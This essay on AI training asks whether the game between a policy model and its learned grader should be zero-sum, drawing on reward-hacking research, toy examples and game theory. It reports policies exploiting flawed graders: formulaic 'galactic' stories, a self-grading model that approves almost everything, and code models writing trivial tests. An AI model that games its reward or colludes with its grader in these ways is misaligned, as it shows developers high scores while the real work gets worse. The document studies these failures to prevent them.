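# Should the game between a policy and its reward model be zero-sum?

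## Policies, graders and the games between them

Reinforcement learning from a learned reward trains one AI model, the policy, using scores from a second model, the grader. The policy produces responses, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Depending on the design, researchers also call the grader a reward model, a verifier, a discriminator or an auditor. Developers use the method mainly where no program can check an answer. A unit test can show whether code works, but no comparable test exists for a short story or a counsellor's reply to a patient, so a model fitted to human judgements scores these responses in place of people.

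The grader is an imperfect stand-in for the designers' intentions. The gold reward of a response is the score it would get from a judge who applied those intentions exactly, which nobody can observe during training. Reward hacking happens when the grader's score rises while the gold reward stays flat or falls. One remedy is to train the grader too, in response to what the policy does. The two then adapt to each other, which makes training a two-player game. The type of game depends on what the grader is rewarded for, and published proposals differ on this.

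### How a policy learns from a grader

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the standard procedure in three steps. Developers first sample pairs of responses from the policy and collect judgements of which response in each pair is better. They then fit the grader to those judgements, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, which ties preferences to differences in score:

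P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, r is the grader's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores predict an even split of judgements, a one-point lead predicts that 73% favour the higher-scoring response, and a two-point lead predicts 88%. Fitting the grader means finding the scores that make the recorded judgements most probable.

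In the third step the developers train the policy π to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from a reference, normally the policy before reinforcement learning. The number β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) use a common update method. They sample sixteen responses to the same prompt, subtract the group's mean score from each response's score, and make the above-average responses more likely. Only differences in score matter, so a grader that took a tenth of a point off every response would not change what the policy learns.

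The grader normally stays fixed throughout the third step. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives the practical reason that a fixed grader provides a stationary objective.

### Three responses and a flawed grader

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. S is sound, P is partial, and H looks like a good answer but is worthless.

| Response | Gold reward | Flawed grader's score |
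|---|---|---|
| S (sound) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P (partial) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H (deceptive) | 0 | 0.9 |

The grader's score exactly matches the gold reward for two of the three responses, but a policy free to choose any response still learns to give H, which scores 0.9 and has a gold reward of 0. Choosing at random would have averaged a gold reward of 0.43, so training has made the policy worse.

The KL penalty reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. With the penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). If the reference policy picks evenly and β is 0.1, H ends up with 72% of the probability, S with 27% and P with 1%. The average score rises from 0.73 to 0.87 and the average gold reward drops from 0.43 to 0.22. At β = 1 the gold reward drops only to 0.41, but that is because the policy has hardly moved. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large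 Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues that for language models the penalty treats all departures from the reference alike, whatever their direction, and a policy can pick up a trick such as a flattering tone with very little divergence.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the grader's error about H in particular to its training data, which came from an earlier policy. As optimisation changes the policy, its responses come to differ from anything in that data, and the grader has to extrapolate. The grader's errors need not be mostly overestimates, but optimisation will still find the responses it overrates, because those receive higher rewards.

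Real training runs show the same pattern. Baldo and colleagues trained a language model for 200 steps against a fixed grader fitted to clinical psychologists' preferences, and separately against one fitted to readers' preferences between stories. Both graders' scores kept rising. On an outside counselling benchmark, the policy's score peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 over the last quarter of training. On a creative writing benchmark, its score fell from 58.9 to 56.0. About 60% of the counselling replies came to open with the word "Okay", and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The benchmarks only estimate the gold reward, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but a grader that favours galactic stories for every prompt is plainly inaccurate.

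An older experiment on Atari games has a cleaner measure of performance, because the game's own score serves as the gold reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the experiment, in which a fully trained grader was frozen and a new policy was trained against it from scratch. The policy's score from the grader rose, while its game score plummeted.

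*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about many attributes of the world but can put only some of them into the reward. It gives conditions under which optimising any such incomplete reward indefinitely drives the designer's overall utility arbitrarily low. In the same model, letting the designer revise the reward over time can improve outcomes.

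### Why keep training the grader

The idea of an adversarial grader is about as old as the modern literature on reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that a potentially powerful learner ordinarily faces a reward function that is "a static object" and cannot respond to attempts to game it. The paper proposes making the reward function an agent too, one that searches for situations the learner rates highly but a human rates poorly. It compares this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The proposal requires the checking agent to be more powerful than the learner, "in a somewhat subtle sense".

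Leike and colleagues give a more mundane argument. If people keep labelling responses while the policy trains, the grader's training data includes the responses the policy now produces, and the grader's trainers can correct a loophole soon after the policy finds it. In the three-response example, one label on H would be enough.

Wolf and colleagues ran the whole three-step procedure four times, each time collecting new preferences on the latest policy's responses and fitting a new grader. A much larger model stood in for the human judges, which let them measure a gold reward directly. In the first round, policies that strayed far from the reference fell to negative gold rewards, but by the fourth round they stayed positive. The gap between the grader's score and the gold reward also narrowed. The gains flattened after three rounds, however, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained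 after four under every design they tried. Starting each round from the previous round's policy worked badly, because a policy that had learned to exploit a grader often failed to recover.

The newer evidence is mixed too. Baldo and colleagues retrained their grader on the bad habits they had discovered, but the policy still hacked it. They had more success when a separate language model read a sample of the policy's responses every five training steps and wrote penalties based on it. With these penalties, late-training benchmark scores were 3.84 instead of 3.39 for counselling and 60.8 instead of 56.0 for writing. So a grader that responds quickly can help a good deal, though these results don't settle what its objective should be. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and grader that adapt to each other without outside labels can settle into shared blind spots. They describe recent proposals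 that instead set the two against each other, training the grader to minimise what the policy maximises.

These proposals give the grader different jobs. Wolf and colleagues refit it to be accurate on new labels. *Concrete Problems* would have it search for overrated responses. The adversarial proposals set it directly against the policy. Game theory has terms for these differences.

### The terms of the game

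A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff that each player tries to increase. The policy's strategy is a distribution over responses, and the grader's is an assignment of scores. A best response is a strategy that gives a player its highest payoff when the other player's strategy is fixed. H is the policy's best response to the flawed grader. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone, as when two drivers both keep to the left.

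Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, sorts games by how the payoffs relate:

- In a zero-sum game one player's gain is always the other's equal loss. In matching pennies, one player wins a penny if two coins match and the other wins it if they differ. Games whose payoffs add up to some other fixed number behave the same way.
- In a common-payoff game both players receive the same amount, like two people carrying a piano who either get it upstairs or don't.
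- In a general-sum game the payoffs need not be opposed or identical. A buyer and a seller both gain from a sale and disagree about the price.

Nash equilibrium treats the players as moving at the same time. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits first, and the other, the follower, sees the commitment and responds. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses its commitment anticipating that response. Commitment can help the leader. For example, in a small general-sum game that Garrido-Merchán works through, the first player earns 2 when both move at once and 3.5 when it can commit to an even mixture of its two actions. This advantage disappears in zero-sum games, provided the leader can randomise and the follower sees only the probabilities. A follower who also sees the action the leader plays can do better, and in matching pennies would win every time.

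Either player can lead. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) studies a zero-sum game in which the policy commits first and an adversary then reacts to the actual response it produces. Ordinary practice is closer to the grader leading, since developers choose the scores and the policy then optimises against them. In that order, reward hacking is the follower's best response to a badly chosen reward or, as Garrido-Merchán puts it, "the follower doing its job on a misspecified commitment". The flawed grader committed to scoring H at 0.9, so the policy produced H.

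Retraining a grader does not by itself make it a leader in this sense. In the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, each new grader fits the responses of the last policy, and each new policy exploits the latest grader. Neither side chooses its move by anticipating how the other will respond. Training also may never reach an equilibrium, even if one exists. In matching pennies, for example, two players who keep switching to their best responses cycle forever.

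### One payoff for the policy, three for the grader

In every game considered so far, the policy's payoff is the average score of its responses, minus any KL penalty. The disagreement is only about the grader's payoff. Three aims come up repeatedly, and they can sound the same in conversation because each seems to describe a grader that doesn't get fooled. Below, p(y) is the probability that the policy gives response y, r(y) is the response's score and g(y) is its gold reward.

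- To beat the policy, pay the grader −Σ p(y) r(y), the policy's average score with the sign reversed.
- To score accurately, pay it minus the mean squared error, the average of (r(y) − g(y))² over a set of labelled responses.
- To produce good behaviour, pay it Σ p(y) g(y), the gold reward of what the policy does.

We compare three graders: the flawed one, a generous one that overrates everything, and a blank one that gives every response zero. The policy responds to each grader without a KL penalty, and we measure accuracy by weighting all three responses equally.

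| Grader | Scores for S, P, H | Policy's best response | Payoff for beating the policy | Payoff for accuracy | Payoff for good behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 | H | −0.9 | −0.27 | 0 |
| Generous | 1, 0.9, 0.9 | S | −1 | −0.34 | 0.8 |
| Blank | 0, 0, 0 | any | 0 | −0.30 | between 0 and 0.8 |

A different grader is best under each aim. The blank grader is best at beating the policy, but it gives the policy no incentive to choose S over H. The flawed grader is the most accurate of the three but produces the worst behaviour. The generous grader has the largest average error but produces the right response, because its errors happen to leave S with the highest score. A perfect grader, with scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0, would satisfy the second and third aims but would still rank below the blank grader on the first.

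The first payoff makes the game zero-sum by construction, while the second and third make it general-sum. Under the second, if a grader has underrated S at 0.6, raising the score to 0.8 benefits both players, but cutting H from 0.9 to 0 benefits the grader and harms the policy. Under the third, both players receive 0.8 when the scores are perfect and the policy produces S. With the flawed scores, the policy receives 0.9 for producing H and the grader receives nothing.

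The third payoff is also unusual in that it doesn't include the grader's scores. They affect it only through the policy's response, so the natural version of the game has the grader move first. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats reward design this way and concludes that using a preference-trained grader directly is suboptimal when the policy also faces a KL penalty. Fitting the preference data well and steering the policy well are therefore different problems, even when the policy doesn't exploit the grader.

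The aims also differ in how much knowledge they require. Anyone can compute the first payoff, since it uses only the grader's scores. The second requires gold rewards for the labelled responses, and a label on S gives no information about H. The third requires the gold reward of whatever the policy produces, including responses nobody anticipated. A designer who could supply that on demand could train the policy on it and would not need the grader.

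## What an equilibrium would have to guarantee

The case for training the grader as a player usually rests on the claim that, at equilibrium, the policy can no longer exploit the grader. If this only means that the policy can't raise its score, it is true by the definition of an equilibrium. Even a policy that always gives H can't raise its score against the flawed grader. The claim is informative only if it ties the scores to the gold reward. It can do that in several ways, some much more demanding than others.

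### Unhackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed a very strict one. Write J_r(π) for a policy's average score and J_g(π) for its average gold reward. The grader and the gold reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J_r(π) > J_r(π′) and J_g(π) < J_g(π′)

The reward model's score and the gold reward are unhackable if no change of policy raises the score while lowering the gold reward. Skalse and colleagues count any such reversal, not only those involving optimal policies, because training is unpredictable and may stop anywhere.

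They then proved that very few graders qualify. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a grader and a gold reward are unhackable only if one of them is constant or the two rank every policy identically. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem allows both.)

This is because average rewards are linear in the policy's probabilities. Suppose a grader correctly scores S at 0.8 and H at 0, but scores P at 0.2 when its gold reward is 0.5. The three responses are still in the right order. But a policy that gives S or H with equal probability has a higher average score than one that always gives P (0.4 against 0.2) and a lower average gold reward (0.4 against 0.5). Only a score of exactly 0.5 for P rules out every such reversal. If P scores 0.49, a policy that gives S 62% of the time and H otherwise outscores it, with an average gold reward of only 0.496. If P scores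 0.51, it outscores a policy that gives S 63% of the time and H otherwise, even though that policy's average gold reward is 0.504.

The same thing happens in general. Moving probability from one response to another changes the average score and the average gold reward, each at its own constant rate. Unless the two sets of rates are proportional, some small shift raises the score and lowers the gold reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) states in terms of gradients that if the score rises and the gold reward falls in some direction from some policy, a reversal exists nearby. So it doesn't help to consider only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic, because those sets still contain small regions in which a policy can move in every direction. In tasks with many steps, the argument applies to how often the policy takes each action in each state, because total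 reward is linear in those counts.

The theorem does not apply to finite sets of policies. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 by the gold reward. A grader that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable. One that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together. But the two-room grader also becomes hackable once the robot can randomise. Cleaning the attic and bedroom 60% of the time, and nothing otherwise, scores an average of 1.2 by either measure. The grader ranks that above cleaning the attic and kitchen, which scores 1 from the grader and 2 by the gold reward. Language models sample their responses, so the stochastic result is more relevant to them.

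If "unexploitable" means unhackable over all policies, and the gold reward is not constant, then an equilibrium can guarantee it only if the grader ranks all policies exactly as the gold reward does or gives them all the same score. A grader that scores every policy the same qualifies because no policy can gain score from it. The definition therefore excludes nearly every useful grader but admits a useless one. Skalse and colleagues themselves call it "arguably too strict", mainly because it counts behaviour with a low score and a high gold reward, which optimisation is unlikely to find. They also note that a hackable grader need not get hacked.

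### Comparison with a baseline

*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) explains that a looser definition must specify what makes a reward a reasonable proxy and how badly a policy must do before its behaviour counts as hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines both relative to a baseline policy. A grader is a reasonable proxy if its scores correlate positively with the gold reward on the baseline's behaviour. It is hackable if a policy that maximises its score earns a lower gold reward than the baseline.

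One of their cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share a highway with human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as every car drives the way a human would. When the autonomous cars were trained to maximise it, they learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moved freely while the cars trying to join it waited indefinitely.

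In the three-response example, if the baseline produces S 50% of the time, P 49% and H 1%, the flawed grader's scores have a correlation of 0.84 with the gold reward, because H is rare. But a policy that maximises the score always produces H, and its gold reward falls from the baseline's 0.645 to 0, so the grader is hackable. If H's score is lowered from 0.9 to 0.7, the policy produces S and beats the baseline, so the grader is no longer hackable in this sense. It is still hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, because it ranks H above P.

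That is what the looser definition saves. The grader can be wrong by any amount about behaviour the baseline never shows, provided that the errors don't draw the policy below the baseline. The definition also comes with a guarantee. For any policy π that gives only responses the baseline sometimes gives, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

(J_g(π) − J_g(base)) / σ_g ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (J_r(π) − J_r(base)) / σ_r − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ]

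Here ρ is the correlation, σ_g and σ_r are the standard deviations of gold reward and score under the baseline, and χ² measures how far π has moved from the baseline. With the flawed grader, moving entirely to S gives χ² = 1, and the bound guarantees a gold reward gain of at least 0.08, compared with a true gain of 0.155. Moving entirely to H gives χ² = 99, and the bound guarantees nothing useful.

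In a language-model test of the penalty this suggests, a small grader set the reward and a larger one stood in for the gold reward. The baseline's gold reward was 16.37. Training lowered it to 9.16 without a penalty, but raised it to 16.94 with a χ² penalty and to 16.81 with the usual KL penalty.

This requirement is only as demanding as its baseline. If the baseline picks each of the three responses equally often, a grader that leads the policy to P passes with 0.5 against the baseline's 0.43, even though S was available at 0.8.

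### Four tests

A claim about equilibrium can therefore promise quite different things. Let r* and π* be the grader and policy at an equilibrium. Four tests separate the possible promises:

1. No overpayment: the policy's average score is no higher than its average gold reward, J_r*(π*) ≤ J_g(π*).
2. No loss: no policy that π* could have become has a higher gold reward.
3. Reuse: if developers freeze r* and train a new policy on it, the new policy does not end with a lower gold reward than it started with.
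4. All equilibria: every equilibrium of the game passes, including any the designers did not intend.

The no-overpayment condition depends on the scale of the scores. A grader that added 0.2 to every correct score would fail it, although the policy would learn the same thing. The condition is useful mainly when the grader also gives good responses some minimum score. If the grader scores S at 0.8 or more, the policy can score at least 0.8, and no overpayment then requires its gold reward to be at least 0.8. The two conditions resemble, respectively, the soundness and completeness of a proof system.

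Whether a grader can be reused depends on which new policies the developers might train. The test is the comparison Laidlaw and colleagues make, with each new policy's starting point as the baseline. If a new policy could start anywhere and finish at any policy with a higher score, only an unhackable grader would pass. A realistic guarantee of reuse therefore has to specify which policies it covers.

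### Scores of responses nobody produces

Suppose the grader scores P at 0.5, S at 0.2 and H at 0.3. The policy produces P, and the grader scores P correctly, so it doesn't overrate the policy's output. But the policy gets 0.3 less gold reward than it would by producing S. The grader also fails if it is reused to train a later policy that can't produce P, perhaps because a filter blocks it. That policy learns to produce H, which the grader scores above S. If it began by choosing evenly between S and H, its gold reward falls from 0.4 to 0.

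Whether this is an equilibrium depends on the grader's payoff. If the payoff is accuracy averaged over all three responses, it isn't, because the grader would gain by correcting its scores for S and H. If the payoff is accuracy only on the responses the policy produces, it is an equilibrium, because the grader has no error left to remove and the policy already gives the highest-scoring response. This second payoff is roughly what developers reward when they refit a grader to the latest policy's outputs.

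Labels on the policy's own outputs can check scores only for responses the policy produces. The scores of other responses still determine whether the policy stays where it is, since it stays at P only because S scores lower. Game theorists call a related situation a self-confirming equilibrium, in which players are right about everything they observe but may be wrong about moves that never occur.

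In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) ran the reuse test directly, freezing trained graders and using them to train new policies from scratch, as in the Atari experiment. In a simulated running task, they varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of feedback. Longer training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse. The researchers suspect that the comparisons came to cover mostly good running and included little about how to get from bad running to good, which a new policy has to learn.

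A smaller experiment shows the mechanism more clearly. An agent earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms, so the original policy seldom visited the outer room and the data hardly constrained the graders' scores there. Some graders mistakenly gave high scores to parts of the outer room, and new policies trained on them earned almost no gold reward. Averaging five graders removed these failures and left the original policy's performance unchanged. An evaluation of the original policy alone would have shown no difference between the graders.

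*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that starts from a hand-written reward, repeatedly compares the current policy's behaviour with a baseline's, and corrects the reward where the comparisons contradict it. The paper proves that once the policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the baseline, assuming noiseless preferences over every relevant pair of behaviours. The method also makes the reward unhackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, but only relative to a set of two policies, the current one and the baseline.

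A policy can do no worse than the baseline and still miss a better outcome. In a small example from the paper, the policy reaches a better state than the baseline's and the comparison confirms that ranking, so the corrections stop even though the policy has not visited a still better state. In the paper's experiments, the repaired rewards held up fairly well when reused. New policies trained reliably on them, and longer optimisation did no harm in simulated traffic and pandemic control. In a glucose-monitoring task, however, performance eventually worsened when training ran longer than it had during the repair process.

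### Good equilibria, bad equilibria and reaching them

When the grader's payoff is accuracy on the policy's own responses, the three-response game has at least these equilibria:

| Scores for S, P, H | Policy produces | Policy's score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.5, 0 | S | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | P | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 0 | H | 0 | 0 |

The policy is indifferent in the last row, so H is a best response, and the grader scores H correctly. The grader does not over-reward the policy in any of the three rows. A proof that the top row is an equilibrium would be correct, but it would not establish anything about the other two.

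Economists who design rules for people with private information have long faced the problem that a game with a good equilibrium can also have bad ones. *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) describes a planner who asks three or more people to report a fact they all know and ignores a single dissenter. Since one person's dissent changes nothing, it is an equilibrium for everyone to tell the truth, but also for everyone to tell the same lie. Economists in this field therefore normally require every equilibrium outcome to be good.

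This is sometimes possible even for a designer who doesn't know which outcome is good. In *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) gives the example of an energy authority that must choose between oil and gas without knowing which of two situations its two consumers are in. If it asks them, each gives the answer that favours their preferred fuel, and the authority ends up tossing a coin. If it instead has them play a suitable game in which each chooses between two moves, there is exactly one equilibrium in each situation, and it selects the right fuel. The method works because the consumers know which situation they are in, whereas a policy and grader have no comparable access to the gold reward unless someone supplies it.

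Even if every equilibrium is good, training may not reach one. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies a game in which the policy moves first and the grader refits to its responses. In the three-response example, a policy that anticipated an accurate refit would choose S even while S scored only 0.2, because S would score 0.8 afterwards. Ordinary training follows the current scores and omits the gradient term for how the policy's responses affect the grader's next parameters. The paper shows that without this term, training can miss the Stackelberg equilibrium and settle into exploiting errors that each refit reinforces. In its small-scale tests, this was particularly likely when the grader was too simple to represent the gold reward. Adding an approximation of the missing term prevented the collapse in simulations and in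 training a one-billion-parameter language model.

*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) reports that nobody has found a learning rule with tractable steps that reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point, and conjectures that none exists unless two complexity classes coincide. The known convergence results cover special classes, including two-player zero-sum games and potential games (which include common-payoff games). This is a point in favour of a zero-sum payoff for the grader, although the results concern small, explicitly described games, not neural networks. Convergence also matters only if the zero-sum game's equilibria are worth reaching.

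## A grader paid only for low scores

In the simplest zero-sum design, the grader's reward is the negative of the policy's average score. If every score must lie between 0 and 1, the grader does best by giving every response 0, whatever the policy does, which makes it the blank grader from the earlier comparison.

In every equilibrium of this game, the grader scores all three responses 0. If the policy sometimes gives a response with a positive score, the grader gains by cutting that score to 0. If a response that the policy never gives has a positive score, the policy gains by switching to it. When all three scores are 0, the policy gets 0 whatever it does, so a policy that always gives S is part of an equilibrium, as is one that always gives H.

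Adding a KL penalty to the policy's payoff leaves only one equilibrium, and it isn't useful. The grader gives every response the lowest score, so the policy does best by matching the reference policy, which incurs no penalty, and training returns the model the developers started with. Removing the lower limit on scores doesn't help either. The game would then have no equilibrium, because the grader could always gain by taking another point off every response, and these uniform deductions would give the policy nothing to learn from.

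A fixed total at least forces the grader to compare responses. Suppose the scores for S, P and H must add to 1, so the grader can lower one only by raising another. The grader does best by giving the whole point to whichever response the policy chooses least often. If the policy chooses any response less than a third of the time, the grader can therefore keep the policy's average score below 1/3. Choosing evenly guarantees the policy exactly 1/3. At equilibrium, the policy therefore chooses evenly and the grader scores each response 1/3. The policy's average gold reward is then about 0.43.

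Neither player's payoff includes the gold reward, so the equilibria would be the same if S were worthless and H were sound. Choosing evenly is also much worse with a realistic number of responses, because a language model that gave every possible string of words equal probability would produce almost nothing but gibberish.

The fixed total can make a good policy worse. With the earlier baseline, which gives S 50% of the time, P 49% and H 1%, and a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the equilibrium scores are about 0.20 for S, 0.20 for P and 0.59 for H. The policy again chooses evenly among the three responses, and its gold reward falls from 0.645 to 0.43. This happens because the grader keeps moving points to the rarest response, and H remains the rarest until its score is high enough to outweigh the penalty for producing it.

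### Payoffs that don't add to zero

The grader may behave the same way even if the payoffs no longer cancel. Suppose it earns 10 minus three times the policy's score. The two payoffs then add up to 10 minus twice the score, which isn't constant, but the grader still scores everything 0.

A two-player game is strictly competitive if, whenever a change in both players' strategies raises one player's expected payoff, it lowers the other's. *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2009) proved that in any such game with finitely many actions, one player's payoff equals the other's multiplied by a negative number, plus a constant. The game is therefore zero-sum once one player's payoffs are rescaled and shifted. Some earlier writers had asserted this without proof, while others had treated strictly competitive games as a broader class than zero-sum games.

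One of their two proofs compares the first player's payoffs with the second player's losses, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The two tables must agree on which outcomes are best and worst for the first player. Suppose they disagree somewhere else, and take the outcome where they disagree most. The players can mix their strategies so that the first player's expected payoff equals its payoff from that outcome. Because the game is strictly competitive, the second player's expected loss must then equal its loss from that outcome. But the mixture gives some weight to an outcome on which the tables agree, so its average disagreement is smaller than the largest one, and the two losses can't be equal.

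A grader that can choose any score from 0 to 1 has infinitely many actions. In *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024), Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser extend the theorem to this case, provided each payoff is linear in each player's strategy, as the average score is. They also warn that the players' interests must be opposed over random mixtures of outcomes, not only over single outcomes.

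For example, suppose the grader's payoff is minus the average *squared* score. On any one response, a higher score helps the policy and hurts the grader. But both do better with a response that scores 0.5 than with a gamble that scores 1 with probability 49% and 0 otherwise. The policy's average payoff is 0.5 rather than 0.49, and the grader's is −0.25 rather than −0.49. The game is therefore general-sum, but the grader's best strategy is still to score everything 0. The players' common interest in a general-sum game need not have anything to do with the gold reward.

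The KL penalty also keeps the payoffs from summing exactly to zero, because it lowers only the policy's payoff. This doesn't change the equilibria. The grader can't alter the penalty on a given policy, so adding the penalty to the grader's payoff would leave its best responses unchanged.

### Why the order of play doesn't matter

For a zero-sum game, von Neumann's minimax theorem gives

max over p of [ min over r of Σ p(y) r(y) ] = min over r of [ max over p of Σ p(y) r(y) ]

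The policy commits first on the left and the grader responds, while the order is reversed on the right. The policy earns the common value in either order, and also when both move at once.

*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) shows that the theorem is equivalent to the duality theorem of linear programming, which pairs each problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints with a minimisation problem that has the same optimal value. The fixed-total game is a small example. The policy finds the largest λ such that every response has probability at least λ, and the grader finds the smallest λ such that no score exceeds λ. Each chooses three numbers that add to 1, so both get λ = 1/3.

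General-sum games lack this property. In the last section's game, where the grader's payoff was its accuracy on the policy's own responses, a policy that committed to S would get 0.8, but one that moved at the same time as the grader could be stuck at P with 0.5. The policy's payoff also differed between that game's equilibria. *Two Algorithms for Computing Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2019) lists equal payoffs across equilibria among the attractive features of zero-sum games. It also lists interchangeability, which means that if each player takes its strategy from a different equilibrium, the resulting pair is still an equilibrium. The accuracy game lacks this feature too, because if the grader takes its accurate scores from one equilibrium and the policy takes P from another, the policy would switch to S.

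A designer of a zero-sum game therefore doesn't need to worry about who moves first or which equilibrium the players reach. But this also means that letting the grader commit first can't fix the design, since the grader would commit to giving scores of zero.

### What the zero-sum payoff does well

A policy that plays its equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game is guaranteed at least the game's value against any grader, including one it never trained against. General-sum equilibria don't provide this guarantee. The guarantee covers only the score, so it is useful only if the scores the grader is allowed to give carry information about the gold reward.

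Zero-sum equilibria are also comparatively easy to find. Linear programming solves both zero-sum and strictly competitive games in polynomial time (*Complexity Aspects of Fundamental Questions in Polynomial Optimization*, 2020). With suitable learning rates, certain standard learning methods keep their convergence guarantees even when the game is strictly competitive but not zero-sum (*On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games*, 2022).

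A more practical advantage is that the players can't gain by colluding. Adler and colleagues note that in a strictly competitive game every pair of strategies is Pareto optimal, meaning that one player can gain only if the other loses. If the grader's reward is instead the policy's score without the sign reversed, both players benefit when the grader scores everything 1, so it does, which is as uninformative as scoring everything 0.

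In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) observed this failure when one language model served as both policy and grader. Training could raise the reward by making the grader more permissive, and the model came to approve almost everything. By step 400, its accuracy on IFEval, an instruction-following test that a program can check, had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%, while the reward it gave itself had risen. To prevent this, they trained the grader on labelled examples and added a penalty for approving too much.

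*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes similar collusion when one model writes both programs and their tests. If the model can see the program, it writes trivial tests. The paper instead uses two models with opposed rewards, which lets the test writer read the program and look for its particular bugs.

### Lenient and strict errors

There is some evidence that an imperfect grader should err on the strict side. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked an AI agent's request. The rules covered 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to work out exactly which facts decided each case. So the researchers could compute a gold reward for every explanation, based on whether it cited the deciding facts and left out irrelevant ones. They trained a four-billion-parameter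 model against this exact grader and against deliberately degraded versions of it.

Before this training, the model's gold reward was 0.731. Training with the exact grader raised it to an average of 0.871 over two runs. One lenient grader checked only whether the cited facts were sufficient to settle the decision, so it did not penalise irrelevant ones. The policy learned to cite seven or eight of the ten available facts whether or not they mattered. By the end of one run, this grader's score was 0.940, but the gold reward had fallen to 0.667.

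The researchers also measured how often each degraded grader preferred the worse of two explanations. When the same amount of this ranking error reached the policy's updates, lenient graders did 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones. A lenient error can reward a bad habit that the policy can then learn, whereas a strict error withholds reward from good behaviour and mostly wastes training. When they repeated the experiment with different software, the ratio was 3.2, but the 95% interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

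Several other results limit the conclusion:

- The damage from the lenient grader was 0.218 in the original experiment but only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten replication runs. Tests of adapter size and numerical precision did not explain the difference.
- When the researchers trained on real public access rules, the damage was 0.033 with a standard error of 0.043, which is indistinguishable from zero. The task was easy enough that many training steps taught the model nothing.
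- Strict errors also did harm. A grader that misread each fact's status 30% of the time left the policy at 0.641, slightly below the lenient run described above.

The strict graders that clearly did damage all made random errors, while the lenient ones that the policy exploited had a consistent loophole, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of strictness and randomness. Arunkumar and colleagues acknowledge that Mitsuhashi and colleagues found the reverse in 2026. When random errors were added to the grading of mathematics problems, rejecting correct answers did more harm than accepting incorrect ones.

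Another null result is more relevant to the zero-sum game. Some graders used an outdated copy of the rules and scored the policy far too low, but they still ranked explanations mostly correctly. Policies trained on them finished at 0.875 and 0.840, within the range of the two exact-grader runs. The low scores did no measurable harm when the ranking was mostly correct, but rewarding a grader only for low scores gives it no incentive to rank responses correctly. Its effect would be closer to that of another grader in the same study, which checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. That grader gave nearly every response full marks, so 137 of 150 training steps produced no learning signal. If a grader gave every response 0, no training step would produce a learning signal.

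### Adversaries that set impossible tasks

Researchers had already met this problem in training where an adversary designs the tasks. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained one model to build mazes and another to navigate them. If the builder's reward is the negative of the navigator's, the builder can do best by making the goal unreachable. They saw the equivalent when an adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the adversary could push at full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

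Their remedy, called PAIRED, adds a second navigator and pays the adversary the difference in reward:

regret = U(second navigator) − U(navigator in training)

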